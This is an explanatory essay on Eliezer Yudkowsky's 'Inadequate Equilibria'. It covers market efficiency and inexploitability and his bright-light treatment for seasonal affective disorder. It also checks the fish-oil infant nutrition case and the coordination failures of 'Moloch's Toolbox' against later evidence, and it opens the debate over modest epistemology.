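# Inadequate Equilibria: Eliezer Yudkowsky on why institutions fail and when to trust your own judgment

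## The $20 bill question: efficient, inexploitable and adequate systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a short book about when a person can reasonably expect to do better than the experts and institutions around them. Yudkowsky is a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI published the book in print, as a free website and as a pay-what-you-want download. In *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”*, MIRI noted that the book isn't about AI but ranked it among its most important nontechnical publications, because the ideas in it guide how MIRI judges whether a project is promising.

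When should you think that you can do something unusually well? A patient faces this question after thinking of a treatment that no doctor has mentioned. So does a researcher who finds a field almost empty, as Yudkowsky found AI alignment, and wonders whether there is a good reason for that. Yudkowsky's answer, which he calls inadequacy analysis, is to use people's incentives to work out where a society is likely to have left good opportunities untaken, and to trust your own reasoning more in those places. The rival answer, which he calls modesty, is to distrust your own reasoning whenever it departs from experts or the majority, since you may be deluding yourself.

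He introduces his side with an old joke. Two economists are out walking and one spots a $20 bill on the pavement. The other says it can't be real, or somebody would have taken it. On a quiet street, the second economist is being silly, because people do drop money and you may well be the first to come by. (Yudkowsky once asked twenty youngish people whether they had ever found a $20 bill in the street. Five had, one of them twice.) But suppose the bill has been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York for several hours. Thousands of people have walked past who could see it, would like $20 and needed nobody's permission to pick it up. For the bill to be real and loose, all of them must have failed at something easy. It is much more likely that the bill is fake, that somebody glued it down, or that you are wrong about what you see.

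Yudkowsky thinks the nearest thing to Grand Central in the real economy is the short-term price of one big company's shares relative to another's. Hedge funds offer physics PhDs a great deal of money to work on those prices, and more if they beat the market. They find out quickly when they are wrong. Anyone who spots a systematic error of 1% can make a billion dollars by trading on it, which also corrects the error, and no committee can stop them. So Yudkowsky doesn't believe that he or you can predict a 5% move in Microsoft's shares over the next two months. He deliberately limits this claim to relative prices. He is much less sure that shares as a whole are priced correctly against bonds, because professionals earn their bonuses by picking shares that beat other shares.

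We should expect a different result if any of those conditions is missing. For instance, only the Bank of Japan sets Japan's monetary policy, so an outsider who notices a policy mistake can't correct it by trading.

### Wrong prices that nobody can profit from

A price is efficient, in the sense Yudkowsky borrows from economics, if you can't predict its average future movement. Say a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying put. The average change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so you can't expect to profit on average from buying or short-selling it. A price can be efficient even if you know which way it will probably go, since a 90% chance of gaining $1 and a 10% chance of losing $9 also average out to zero. Efficiency is always relative to what someone knows, so a price that is efficient relative to you can be quite predictable to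 a company director with inside information.

Plenty of prices fail this test without making anybody rich. Color Labs, a photo-sharing startup, raised $41 million, including $20 million from the well-regarded venture capital firm Sequoia. Practically everyone on the forum Hacker News predicted that it would fail. It did, and the team ended up at Apple for $7 million. The onlookers were right and earned nothing, because nobody can short-sell a startup. (To short-sell something is to borrow it, sell it, and buy it back later, at a lower price if all goes well.)

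Houses have the same problem. Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville with 100,000 houses, of which 10,000 come up for sale in a year. Twenty thousand optimists think that prices can only rise, while 10,000 rational hedge fund managers can see that the local shale-oil business may collapse and bring house prices down. If houses were shares, the managers would sell them short until the price fell to a sensible level. But they can't borrow a particular house on West Street and sell it to an optimist. They can only decline to buy, so the 20,000 optimists bid against one another for 10,000 houses until the price is high enough that half of them give up.

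The owner of an overpriced house can profit by selling it, but investors who don't own it can't push the price down. If a house is underpriced, any investor can buy it. In a market like Boomville's, then, you should expect many overpriced houses and few bargains. A careless buyer can easily lose money there, while even a clever one will struggle to make any, so an ordinary buyer is wise to ask whether the price makes sense instead of assuming that it does.

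Such a market is inefficient but inexploitable. Yudkowsky calls a system inexploitable if no strategy you are competent to think up and carry out would knowably get you much more of some resource than other competitors already get. The resource is usually dollars, but it could also be votes or journal publications. It has to be specified because you may be able to exploit a system for one resource but not another.

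Yudkowsky ran into this himself during the 2016 US presidential election. On PredictIt, the only prediction market legally open to Americans, a share that would pay $1 if Hillary Clinton won cost 60 cents. BetFair, a bigger international market, had Clinton at 80%, so a Trump share cost about 20 cents there. Someone who bought one of each would spend 80 cents and collect $1 whichever candidate won, a return of 25% at almost no risk.

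PredictIt charged 10% on profits and 5% on withdrawals, so if Clinton won, the PredictIt share would pay about 91 cents instead of $1. That would cut the 25% return to 14%, before income tax of 28% federal and 9.3% state. PredictIt also limited each contract to $850, and the law barred Americans from using BetFair. Yudkowsky considered just buying Clinton shares on PredictIt, but calculated an expected profit of not much more than $30. Without the fees, taxes and limits, other traders would have closed the price gap long before.

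### Adequacy, and why one altruist may not be enough

Adequacy is about what a society gets done, whether or not anyone can profit from noticing a failure, and it is measured in two units, such as dollars and lives saved. Part of a society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity to do so, and inadequate if one remains. More generally, Yudkowsky calls a system inadequate when a large group of people could follow strategies that turn one thing into another at some desired rate, but the strategies they actually follow do worse. He is mostly interested in cases where many of those people would themselves prefer the better rate but something keeps blocking it. A claim of inadequacy has to specify the rate, because every system is inadequate at some rate.

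To show how an obvious opportunity can go untaken, Yudkowsky builds a toy model of academic research in which every project needs an academic and a grantmaker. The academics want citations, and at least one of them is practically certain to take any visible chance to earn two per workday, such as 80 citations for 40 days' work. That rate is far above the average paper's. The grantmakers are at first altruists who will fund anything that yields one quality-adjusted life-year (QALY, a year of life weighted by how healthy it is) per $100.

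Every project that clears both bars gets done. A project that would yield 1,000 QALYs per dollar but few citations does not, so the field looks badly inadequate. It is also easy to repair. If one academic who cares more about QALYs than citations joins the field, that person takes the 1,000-QALY project, which funders are eager to support. A second such academic takes the next best project, at 500 QALYs per dollar, and so on.

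Suppose that the grantmakers want prestige, which Yudkowsky measures in "microHawkings". At least one of them will always pay a dollar for 20 microHawkings, or $50,000 for a full association with Stephen Hawking. Suppose also that a project would save 100 QALYs per dollar but bring neither citations nor prestige. An altruistic academic can't find the money to do it, and an altruistic grantmaker can't find a qualified academic to fund. One person in the right place could fix the first system, but this one has two broken parts, and fixing only one achieves nothing. This is roughly what economists call a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

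The model is a thin account of real universities. Yudkowsky assumes the prestige motive for the sake of argument, citing the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that grants to academia are mostly about prestige. He also admits that academia matches researchers to funders far less efficiently than a stock exchange matches buyers to sellers, so even a project that meets both requirements may not happen. There are also ways out of the trap, since the two altruists might find each other and some projects are so cheap that they need no grantmaker. Still, the model shows that a great opportunity can go unused for years even though nobody has overlooked it.

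People who understand this often still make what Yudkowsky calls the Free Energy Fallacy. "Free energy" means easy gains that nobody inside a system has yet taken. An efficient market has none, because traders have already exploited every predictable price change. A bad academic field has none either, at least not in the things that academics compete for. The fallacy is to see that a system does its official job badly and conclude that you could take it over by doing the job well. Suppose you bring a better research method to a field that produces poor research. The researchers have no time to try it, because they spend all their time pursuing publications. The journals are already choosing among papers from prestigious institutions, and the funders have thousands of other applicants who look safer than you do. Your method might tip the balance if you already matched your rivals in everything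 else, but as a newcomer you don't.

So doing better than an inadequate system is often much easier than being rewarded for it. The places to look are those where you don't need anything the insiders are competing for.

Bad incentives aren't the only reason gains go untaken. In *Activation Energies and Uncertainty* (2017), whpearson, a reader of the book with a background in chemistry, points out that some reactions release a lot of energy but need a spark to start. New rocket companies are similar. The payoff may be large, but starting one takes a lot of money, and nobody can say beforehand how much. This seems right, and it makes inadequacy analysis harder. An untaken opportunity may mean that nobody has a reason to take it, or just that trying costs more than you think.

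### A hundred and thirty light bulbs

Yudkowsky's favourite small example is his attempt to treat his wife Brienne's severe seasonal affective disorder (SAD), a depression that comes back every winter. The standard treatment is half an hour a day in front of a 10,000-lux lightbox (lux measures how much light falls on a surface). By 2014 Brienne had tried a lightbox for an hour a day and it hadn't helped, but a winter stay in Chile had. Yudkowsky thought that if the lightbox failed and the Sun worked, the obvious next step was more light. He hung 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom, which brought the apartment to about 2,000 lux all day.

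Yudkowsky puts numbers to the sceptic's argument. Suppose 7% of the population has severe SAD and lightboxes help about half of those who try them. A cure for the rest would then transform the lives of some 3% of Americans, or 9 million people, at around $1,000 each. Somebody could build a company on that. Since nobody has, the sceptic concludes that the idea probably doesn't work, for the same reason that the bill in Grand Central is probably glued down.

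The 7% may be too high. *Phototherapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder* (White, 2025) puts SAD at 0.5% to 2.4% of the US population, while *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment* (Jahan-Mihan, Stevens and colleagues, 2024), a review of treatments for depression, gives 1.4% to 9.7% for North America. White's range would reduce the sceptic's 9 million people to between 750,000 and 3.6 million. That is still a decent market, so the objection still holds.

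Yudkowsky's reply is that the floor of this particular station isn't very busy. Lots of people would cure SAD if they could do it by pressing a button. Hardly anyone organises a career around finding odd new alternatives to the lightbox, in the way that traders organise theirs around mispriced shares. Researchers compete for papers and grants, and he saw no reason to think that the competition would have thrown up this experiment. He did look. He searched online for a couple of hours, and later bought a used $6 volume of papers on SAD, and found nobody who had tried to treat stubborn cases with much brighter or much longer light. He still wouldn't have bet at odds far from even that no such study existed. (He also tried to save money with cheap LEDs from Hong Kong. They turned out to be dim and ugly, so on that point the market had known better.)

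Much of the case for trying the bulbs did not depend on the state of medicine. They cost about $600 and carried little obvious risk, and the alternative was spending four months a year in South America. A one-in-ten chance of success would have been more than enough to justify buying them, even for someone who accepted most of the sceptic's argument.

Yudkowsky reports that the lights mostly cured Brienne's symptoms in the winter of 2015. The following winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights, they only partly worked, though she suffered much less than in earlier years and had no suicidal thoughts. The partial relapse is what you would expect if the light was relieving her symptoms, but this is one patient, with no comparison, in an illness that varies from year to year anyway. Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people,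 because most things don't work reliably for depression, but he expected it to work often enough to be worth trying in severe cases that resist other treatment.

The record fairly clearly contradicts Yudkowsky on whether anyone had tried it before. In the first controlled trial of light therapy, in 1984, patients sat under 2,500 lux for three hours in the morning and another three in the evening (Terman, 2005). The light was a little brighter than in Yudkowsky's apartment, and the setup was nothing like a modern lightbox. An early trial in people with a milder form of the condition, *Phototherapy in individuals with and without subsyndromal seasonal affective disorder*, found that five hours of bright light a day worked better than two.

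Lighting a whole room wasn't new either. Rastad, Ulfberg and Lindberg (2011), in *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life*, trace light rooms to Swedish research in the 1980s. Patients sit together in the mornings, reading or talking, in rooms lit to between 1,500 and 6,000 lux. In one survey, 39 of the 99 Swedish psychiatric departments that replied offered light rooms. A randomised trial, *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* (2008), assigned 50 adults to a light room or a waiting list. Of the 24 people analysed in each group, 13 in the light room improved by at least half, and nobody on the waiting list did. People on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, so the difference probably overstates the treatment's effect.

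Unlike these studies, Yudkowsky lit a home all day for someone a lightbox hadn't helped. Rastad and colleagues had excluded such patients by ruling out anyone with previous light treatment, so part of the idea was new. But an intelligent person with a search engine, two hours and a textbook came away thinking that nobody had tried long hours of room-level light, when many Swedish clinics were offering something close to it. That can be read as a failure of the medical system to spread what it knows, which Yudkowsky's theory allows for. It is also a warning about his method, because failing to find earlier attempts turned out to be weak evidence that there weren't any.

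The Swedish rooms do show a kind of inadequacy, though not the one he suspected. In 2007 SBU, the country's official assessor of medical methods, noted in *Light Therapy for Depression, and Other Treatment of Seasonal Affective Disorder* that light rooms were well established but that nobody had published a satisfactory controlled study of them. Doctors had thought of the treatment and were using it, but they hadn't tested it properly.

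Light therapy began with an idea from someone who wasn't a doctor. Norman Rosenthal, the psychiatrist who led the 1984 work, recalls in The Carlat Report's *Norman Rosenthal, MD* that the first patient was an engineer who had charted his moods against the length of the day and suggested the treatment himself. In that case, researchers took up the idea and ran a trial.

After the book came out, Fabienne Sandkühler and colleagues ran a randomised trial of bright, whole-room, all-day (BROAD) light therapy. Sandkühler and a co-author, Jan Brauner, thanked Yudkowsky for inspiring the trial and helping them find funding. This fits the toy model fairly well, since the trial needed a willing researcher and a willing funder at the same time. The journal, however, accepted the paper with very minor changes.

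As Jahan-Mihan and colleagues describe the trial, 62 people received either bright light at home for six hours a day or a 10,000-lux lightbox for 30 minutes a day. Both groups improved by similar amounts. The researchers who ran the trial thought the bright room was less confining than staying in front of a box.

This is decent news for anyone who hates sitting at a lightbox, but less than Yudkowsky's story might lead you to hope for, because far more light didn't produce a clearly larger benefit. With 62 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference (SBU estimated that it takes about 100 to show that a light room is moderately better than a placebo). The trial also had no placebo or untreated group, so the result depends on other evidence that lightboxes work, which is modest. *A Comprehensive Overview of the Neural Mechanisms of Light Therapy* cites a meta-analysis of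 19 randomised trials that found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which is between small and medium. SBU's 2007 review of lightbox studies found no significant difference from placebo in how many patients improved by half.

There is also some reason to doubt that brightness matters most. *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light* (Meesters, Dekker and colleagues, 2011) found that 750 lux of bluish white light worked as well as the usual 10,000 lux. The colour may make up for the dimness, or a good part of the benefit in both groups may come from expecting to get better. Either explanation would weaken the case for adding more bulbs until the treatment works.

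None of this settles Yudkowsky's narrower prediction about people whom lightboxes don't help, because two treatments can do equally well on average and still help different people. *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder* (Giordano, Longo and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial in which patients spend either at least six hours a day at home under lamps with parallel beams that imitate sunlight, or half an hour a day at a lightbox. There are no results yet, and the trial excludes anyone who has had light therapy in the previous four months, so a patient who had just tried a lightbox without success couldn't join.

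## Moloch's Toolbox: why known improvements are not made

Yudkowsky's next example is the fat that a hospital feeds a baby through a vein. Parents can't change it themselves, the way anyone with $600 to spare can hang up a lot of light bulbs. He uses the example to explain how a society can know of an improvement for years without making it.

The chapter's title comes from "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander borrowed Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He thought that when everyone in a system hates it, nobody in particular keeps it going, and that blaming a demon makes this easier to notice.

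Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. In the first, the person who decides would gain little by doing the right thing, or would lose by it. In the second, the person who decides lacks information that somebody else has but can't pass on credibly. In the third, a system is broken in several places, so nobody can repair it alone, although everyone could move together to a better arrangement that would last. He calls a system stuck in this way an inferior equilibrium, and he thinks this group matters most.

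### Soybean oil and fish oil

Some babies can't absorb enough food through the gut, often because they have short bowel syndrome, and hospitals feed them intravenously. The designers of the original formula matched the proportions of fat, protein and carbohydrate in breast milk, but they treated fat as one substance, and from 1961 all of it came from soybean oil. Soybean oil is rich in omega-6 fats and lacks DHA, an omega-3 fat that the body uses as a structural material. The body can make DHA from a plant omega-3, but only inefficiently, and omega-6 competes for the same chemical pathway. Many of these babies develop liver disease. Yudkowsky blames the soybean oil for this, and for brain damage and deaths.

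Yudkowsky takes his figures from a popular health book by Jaminet and Jaminet. Of 49 infants on soybean oil, 12 died and 6 needed a liver transplant. Of 42 who switched to fish oil, 3 died and 1 needed a transplant, which cuts the rate of death or transplant from 37% to 9%. Yet in 2012, by his account, only one hospital in the United States, Boston Children's, could provide the fish-oil version. By 2016 other doctors could get Omegaven, a fish-oil emulsion made by the German company Fresenius Kabi, but only with a special permit from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and only for babies who already had liver damage.

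The figures match the original study, *Parenteral fish oil improves outcomes in patients with parenteral nutrition-associated liver injury* (2009), but that study was neither randomised nor blinded. Doctors gave fish oil to 42 infants and compared them with 49 others from the same period who had stayed on soybean oil. All 91 had short bowel syndrome and cholestasis, in which poor bile flow damages the liver. The groups may have differed in how ill they were or in what other care they got, which may explain some of the gap in deaths. Still, 12 infants died on soybean oil and 3 on fish oil, which is a very good reason to run a randomised trial.

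### Why aren't there riots?

Yudkowsky explains the delay through a conversation between three characters. The Visitor comes from a world where people coordinate much better than we do. Cecie, a "Conventional Cynical Economist", answers the Visitor's questions by pointing to incentives. Simplicio, a student who hasn't taken economics, blames people for being cowards, sheep and psychopaths.

The Visitor first asks why there aren't riots, and Cecie replies that hardly anybody knows about the babies. The Visitor objects that if one person in a theatre notices a fire, that person shouts and then everybody knows, and asks why that doesn't work here.

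Cecie's answer is the lemons problem, which economists usually explain with used cars. Suppose a sound car is worth $10,000. You can't tell a sound car from a bad one (a lemon), and the seller will call it sound either way, so you offer only $8,000. Some owners of sound cars then refuse to sell. Lemons become a larger share of the cars for sale, so buyers offer even less and more owners of sound cars drop out. Public outrage works similarly. Many people shout that their cause is urgent, and a listener can't easily tell which of them are right, so someone who really does know about dying babies sounds like everyone else. The story also spreads badly, because it has no villain and you need some biochemistry to follow it.

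In the Visitor's world, people would leave this to scientists. One reports a suspicious result, two others independently check it, and all three get the credit. Cecie explains that on Earth nearly all the credit goes to whoever found the result first. The best journals won't publish a mere repetition, and a large trial costs a lot and brings its researchers little fame. So researchers produce many small studies, each just big enough to get a "statistically significant" result.

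The Visitor suggests combining the small studies, and Cecie replies that our scientists' statistical customs don't allow it. She is wrong about medicine, where researchers routinely pool trials and had already done so for these emulsions before the book came out. Kapoor, Glover and Malviya (2015), in *Alternative lipid emulsions versus pure soy oil based lipid emulsions*, combined the trials in premature babies and found too little evidence to recommend any emulsion over soybean oil, or soybean oil over the others. Most babies in such trials don't have short bowel syndrome, so the review didn't settle Yudkowsky's case.

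### Craigslist and Danslist

The Visitor keeps asking why people don't just ignore the journals. Cecie begins her answer with Craigslist, a crude website for classified ads, and an imaginary better rival called Danslist. Buyers and sellers each go where the other group is. Yudkowsky calls this a two-factor market.

To see how buyers and sellers can get stuck on Craigslist, suppose there are 100 of each, and each person uses only one site. A buyer on Craigslist gains $1 for each seller there, while a buyer on Danslist gains $1.50 for each seller there. Sellers gain the same amounts from buyers.

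| Sellers on Danslist | Gain to a buyer on Craigslist | Gain to a buyer on Danslist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 |
| 40 | $60 | $60 |
| 67 | $33 | $100.50 |
| 100 | $0 | $150 |

If everyone starts on Craigslist, each person gets $100. A buyer who moves to Danslist alone finds no sellers and gets nothing, and a seller who moves alone finds no buyers. So nobody moves, although everybody would get $150 if they all did. Once they had all moved, nobody would want to go back, so they need help only with making the move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, two people do best by cooperating but each is always tempted to cheat, so an agreement needs somebody to enforce it.

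A threshold pledge could provide that help. Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site, takes backers' money only if a project reaches its target. Similarly, users could each promise to move to Danslist once 67 buyers and 67 sellers have signed. If too few sign, nobody moves, so nobody loses anything. If enough sign, each of them gets at least $100.50, which is more than they would get on Craigslist. The 33 buyers and 33 sellers still on Craigslist would then get $33 each, so they would probably follow.

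The scheme assumes that people keep their promises and agree on what to switch to. In the comments on the chapter's second half, Yudkowsky's *Moloch’s Toolbox (2/2)* (2017), one reader proposed an app for such pledges and gave the example of academics who want to give up conventional statistics. Another replied that academics haven't agreed on a replacement, and a third joked that people would need a pledge to start using pledges.

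Cecie's parable of a magic tower adds hidden information to the two-factor market. Only fairly intelligent and conscientious people can enter the tower, and going in takes four years off your life. Employers can't measure those qualities directly, so they start asking for proof that an applicant has been inside. Soon somebody puts up a fence and charges hundreds of thousands of dollars for entry. A cheaper second tower doesn't help much. The cleverest applicants still choose the first one because employers prefer it, and employers prefer it because the cleverest applicants go there.

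The towers in the parable stand for American colleges. Yudkowsky cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a degree is mostly an expensive way to prove abilities the student already had. If Caplan is wrong and students learn a good deal in their four years at college, the equilibrium is much less bad than the parable implies.

Journals are stuck in a similar way. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because universities favor candidates who publish there, and universities favor those candidates because the best work appears there. Publishers such as Elsevier can therefore charge high prices for work that academics review without pay. An editor who demanded two independent replications would lose good papers to rival journals. But Cecie mentions a few cases where a field did escape, after a journal's whole editorial board resigned together and started a new journal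 that the field adopted.

### Hospitals, investors and voters

Cecie adds that even a convincing trial might not help the babies, because their doctors might never hear of it. One doctor has to diagnose, plan treatment, carry it out, judge how well it went and often run a business. The Visitor would split these jobs among specialists, but licensing rules on Earth require every doctor to complete the full traditional training. Cecie compares this to a world where carpenters had persuaded legislators to license chair-making. A factory worker who carved only chair arms would need a full apprenticeship, and cheap factory chairs might never have appeared.

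A reformed hospital would also struggle to show that it was better. Few hospitals publish how their patients fare, so the first to do so would be publishing an alarming death rate with nothing to compare it to, while its competitors could reassure patients without releasing their own figures. Reformers also can't found a country with different rules, because governments claim all the useful land and won't sell sovereignty over it. Existing governments tend to copy one another's medical systems.

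The Visitor wonders whether anyone could make money by saving the babies. In the second half of the chapter, Cecie explains how investors can get stuck too. Suppose people widely believe that the best entrepreneurs have red hair. An investor who sees that this is silly should be able to profit by backing a blonde entrepreneur. But a startup needs several rounds of funding and fails if it can't raise one of them, so each investor has to consider what the next one will think. All of them may privately think the belief is silly and still refuse to invest, because each expects the others to act on it.

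Readers of *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* pointed out that an investor with enough money could fund the blonde founder through every round, and that some firms do this. Another reader answered that doing so ties up money the investor could have spread over many startups, so the opportunity is real but worth less than it looks. Yudkowsky reports that some venture capitalists he spoke to accepted his account and others didn't.

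Voters face the same problem. Dennis likes Carol best, then Bob, then Alice, but Alice and Bob are ahead in the polls. If the candidate with the most votes wins, a vote for Carol is wasted, so Dennis votes for Bob. Third parties then attract few votes and few good candidates. Journalists make matters worse by treating an unusual policy as a blunder. Voters follow the journalists, and the policy becomes a blunder. Cecie thinks this explains why American politicians avoided endorsing gay marriage for years and then suddenly rushed to do so, although public opinion had changed slowly. One politician endorsed it and wasn't punished, so others followed.

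This part of the argument is weaker. One reader offered a simpler account of gay marriage, in which politicians change sides when a policy passes 50% support because they want votes. Others noted that Britain and Canada count votes in much the same way as the United States but have more parties, though power there still mostly alternates between two. Britain also held a referendum on voting reform, a subject Cecie claims is too unserious for leading politicians to raise. Voters rejected the reform, and the reader who brought this up blamed the big parties, which stood to lose from the change and campaigned against it. That explanation also relies on incentives, but not on what people believe other people believe.

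### What happened to fish oil

The FDA approved Omegaven in 2018, the year after the book came out. FDA staff explained the decision in AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018). Two single-hospital studies had compared babies on fish oil with past patients on soybean oil, but the staff judged them too weak to show whether either oil was better. The agency relied on evidence that the babies grew, and approved Omegaven as a source of calories and fatty acids for children with cholestasis without accepting that it prevents cholestasis.

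A larger, later study, *Fish Oil Emulsion Reduces Liver Injury and Liver Transplantation in Children* (Gura, Premkumar and colleagues, 2021), compared 189 children on fish oil with 73 earlier patients on soybean oil. Cholestasis cleared up in 65% of the fish-oil group and 16% of the soybean group, and 4% of the fish-oil group had liver transplants, compared with 12% of the soybean group. But the death rates were similar. At the mildest level of disease, they were an estimated 10% on fish oil and 14% on soybean oil, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

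The children on fish oil started out with worse liver readings, which makes their recovery more impressive. But they got at most a third of the other group's maximum dose of fat, so some of the benefit may come from the lower dose. They also had the advantage of later medicine, since the dates were 2004–2018 for fish oil and 1999–2012 for soybean oil, according to the medical blog gutsandgrowth (2021). The researchers had ties to the manufacturer, and one of them, Mark Puder, was due royalties from Omegaven.

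Not every comparison came out this way. *Fish oil-based lipid emulsion in the treatment of parenteral nutrition-associated cholestasis* (Costa, Iannotta and colleagues, 2018) compared 26 very premature babies switched to fish oil with 30 earlier babies who stayed on soybean oil. Cholestasis took 45 days to clear on fish oil and 43 on soybean oil.

Randomised trials would settle the matter, but there are few in babies who already have liver disease. *Systematic review of lipid emulsions for intravenous nutrition in preterm infants* (Kapoor, Malviya and Soll, 2019) found two, with 40 babies in total. In those trials, fish oil roughly halved the risk of cholestasis and made no detectable difference to deaths. The reviewers rated this evidence very low quality. They gave the same rating to the evidence on older babies in *Systematic review of lipid emulsions for intravenous nutrition in term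 and late preterm infants* (2019), where many of the trials had stopped early.

The best trial so far tested prevention. Abrams, Ernst and colleagues, in *Safety and Efficacy of a Composite Lipid Emulsion with Fish Oil* (2024), randomly assigned 161 babies to soybean oil or to a mixture of oils that included fish oil, and neither doctors nor parents knew which a baby was getting. After four weeks, 2 babies on the mixture and 3 on soybean oil had confirmed signs of cholestasis, far too few cases to tell the two apart. By twelve weeks the numbers were 2 and 9, which looks more promising. But in 2026, *Neonatal growth with fish oil or mixed oil lipid emulsions* still described the mixture's effect on the rate of liver disease as uncertain.

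Yudkowsky may also have been partly wrong about why soybean oil does harm. In *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease*, Abi-Aad, Lovell and colleagues (2025) accept that the oil's omega-6 fats promote inflammation, but give a large role to plant sterols, which the liver has difficulty clearing from the blood. In one experiment, mice on fish oil stayed healthy until researchers added a plant sterol to the oil. Infections and gut bacteria also matter.

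As for brain damage, MIMS's *Fish oil lipid emulsion of little neurodevelopmental benefit in ELBW infants* (2022) reports that among 206 children with extremely low birth weight, those given a lipid emulsion containing fish oil did no better than the others in development or behaviour at preschool age. This is only indirect evidence about babies with short bowel syndrome.

Yudkowsky was probably right that soybean oil was injuring babies' livers and that sick babies should get something else. He was much too confident about the deaths, because the difference he quoted shrank in the larger comparison and no randomised trial has confirmed it.

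The FDA has now approved a mixture with 15% fish oil for newborns, according to *PN Lipid Injectable Emulsion Product Shortage Considerations 2025* (2024) from ASPEN, the American society for intravenous and tube feeding. A hospital can therefore choose it from the start, without waiting for the liver to fail.

### Could this story explain anything?

Near the end of the chapter, the Visitor can't believe that none of the world's seven billion people has stepped forward to save the babies. Yudkowsky, who joins the conversation here, agrees that nobody has, and concludes that everyone with the knowledge, altruism and drive to do it must be busy with a worse problem.

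But doctors had been enrolling children to receive fish oil since 2004, and a reader of the chapter found 14 open American studies of Omegaven in a trials registry. The FDA had also prepared an application packet for doctors who wanted to use Omegaven before it was approved, with a simpler procedure for those treating several patients, though Cecie claims that a doctor who gives a baby an unapproved formula will lose their job. The eventual approval didn't depend on the large, convincing study that Cecie thought nobody had a reason to run.

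The same reader had a more ordinary explanation for the delay: the manufacturer had stayed out of the American market. The reader guessed that a trial and a launch would cost about $200 million. With 200 patients a year at $100,000 each, the company would need ten years to recover that. This explanation fits Yudkowsky's first group of causes, since the company would bear the cost and the babies would get most of the benefit, and it works without the towers, the journalists or the voters.

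That is a general problem with the toolbox, because you can tell a story about incentives for any failure. If doctors are slow to adopt fish oil, you can point to lawsuits and licensing. If they had rushed to adopt it and it had proved useless, you could point to the manufacturer's profits and the researchers' royalties. Since you can explain either outcome this way, the explanation gives you no reason to expect one over the other.

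Yudkowsky partly acknowledges this. He warns at the start that he will "play fast and loose" with his three groups so that everything fits. He then classes cognitive bias as information that people can't pass on, because a decision-maker can't tell someone who has spotted a real bias from the hundreds of others who want to be heard. He admits that this argument is a bit silly. Later Simplicio notes that European countries with proportional representation have plenty of problems too, and asks what observable consequences Cecie's theory has. Cecie answers that different systems fail in different ways, and expects politicians under proportional representation to start discussing unusual ideas earlier, whether good or terrible. You could at least check this prediction, though Cecie offers only a few examples, such as Europe's approval of Omegaven.

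A better test is to change the incentives and see what happens. Yudkowsky's favourite example of medical failure used to be infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors run into a large vein. By his figures, these infections killed 60,000 Americans a year and struck another 200,000, who cost $50,000 each to treat, or $10 billion in total. A five-item checklist, with items like washing your hands before touching the line, could cut infections by half or more, but for years many hospitals didn't use one.

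When Yudkowsky looked again in 2015, he found that hospitals had begun to adopt such precautions and that infections had fallen by 43% nationwide. In a note crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, he adds that the Affordable Care Act had tied federal payments to reducing these infections, which was probably a factor. His theory would predict that hospitals would act once they had money at stake. It is also good news that nobody had to rebuild medical training, journals or the voting system first. We can't tell from this how much of the fall was due to the payments, because the precautions were also spreading for other reasons.

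Anaesthesia improved even more. Cecie credits this to anaesthetists who began tracking their patients' outcomes, after which deaths fell by a factor of a hundred. But Hyman and Silver, whom Yudkowsky quotes in a note, say researchers had studied the safety of anaesthesia extensively during the two decades in which death rates barely moved. Rates fell after people began to look for the causes of human error and the profession set standards. Patients often sued when something went wrong, and an anaesthetist who had ignored the standards was much more likely to lose the case.

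## The case against modest epistemology, and its critics

A theory of incentives can tell you that an institution is likely to make mistakes. You still need some reason to think that you can spot them, and when Yudkowsky wrote the book, a growing number of his friends held that you usually have none. This is modesty, or modest epistemology, as he also calls it. It comes in many versions, which rest on roughly the same argument:

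1. When you disagree with people, their reasoning looks bad to you, but yours looks just as bad to them. The disagreement alone doesn't tell you who is right.
2. Most people overrate themselves, so feeling competent is weak evidence that you are.
3. You may think you have better evidence than a feeling, such as good methods. People who are badly wrong think so too.
4. You should therefore move your beliefs towards those of the majority or the experts.

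The book quotes the head of an effective altruism organisation on how people overrate themselves. (Effective altruists look for the best ways to help others with the money available.) The quotation cites the original study of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which unskilled people overestimated their skill. People who scored in the bottom half of a test thought they had beaten about 60% of the others, while people in the top half thought they had beaten about 70%, so their guesses carried only a little information about how well they had done.

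Advocates of modest epistemology recommend taking the outside view, which means judging your chance of being right by how often people in a similar position are right. Someone who takes the inside view just weighs the evidence.

### How much should your own opinion count?

In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, the software developer Hal Finney proposed following the majority opinion unless there were good and convincing reasons not to. He expected this to work best where people hold a wide range of opinions, because their biases then largely cancel out.

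Even a convinced majoritarian has to decide how to combine opinions. Hanson's *Challenges of Majoritarianism* asked whether to take a linear or a geometric average, and the choice can matter a lot. If one person gives a claim a 50% chance and another gives it 0.1%, the linear average is about 25%, while the geometric average of their odds gives about 3%.

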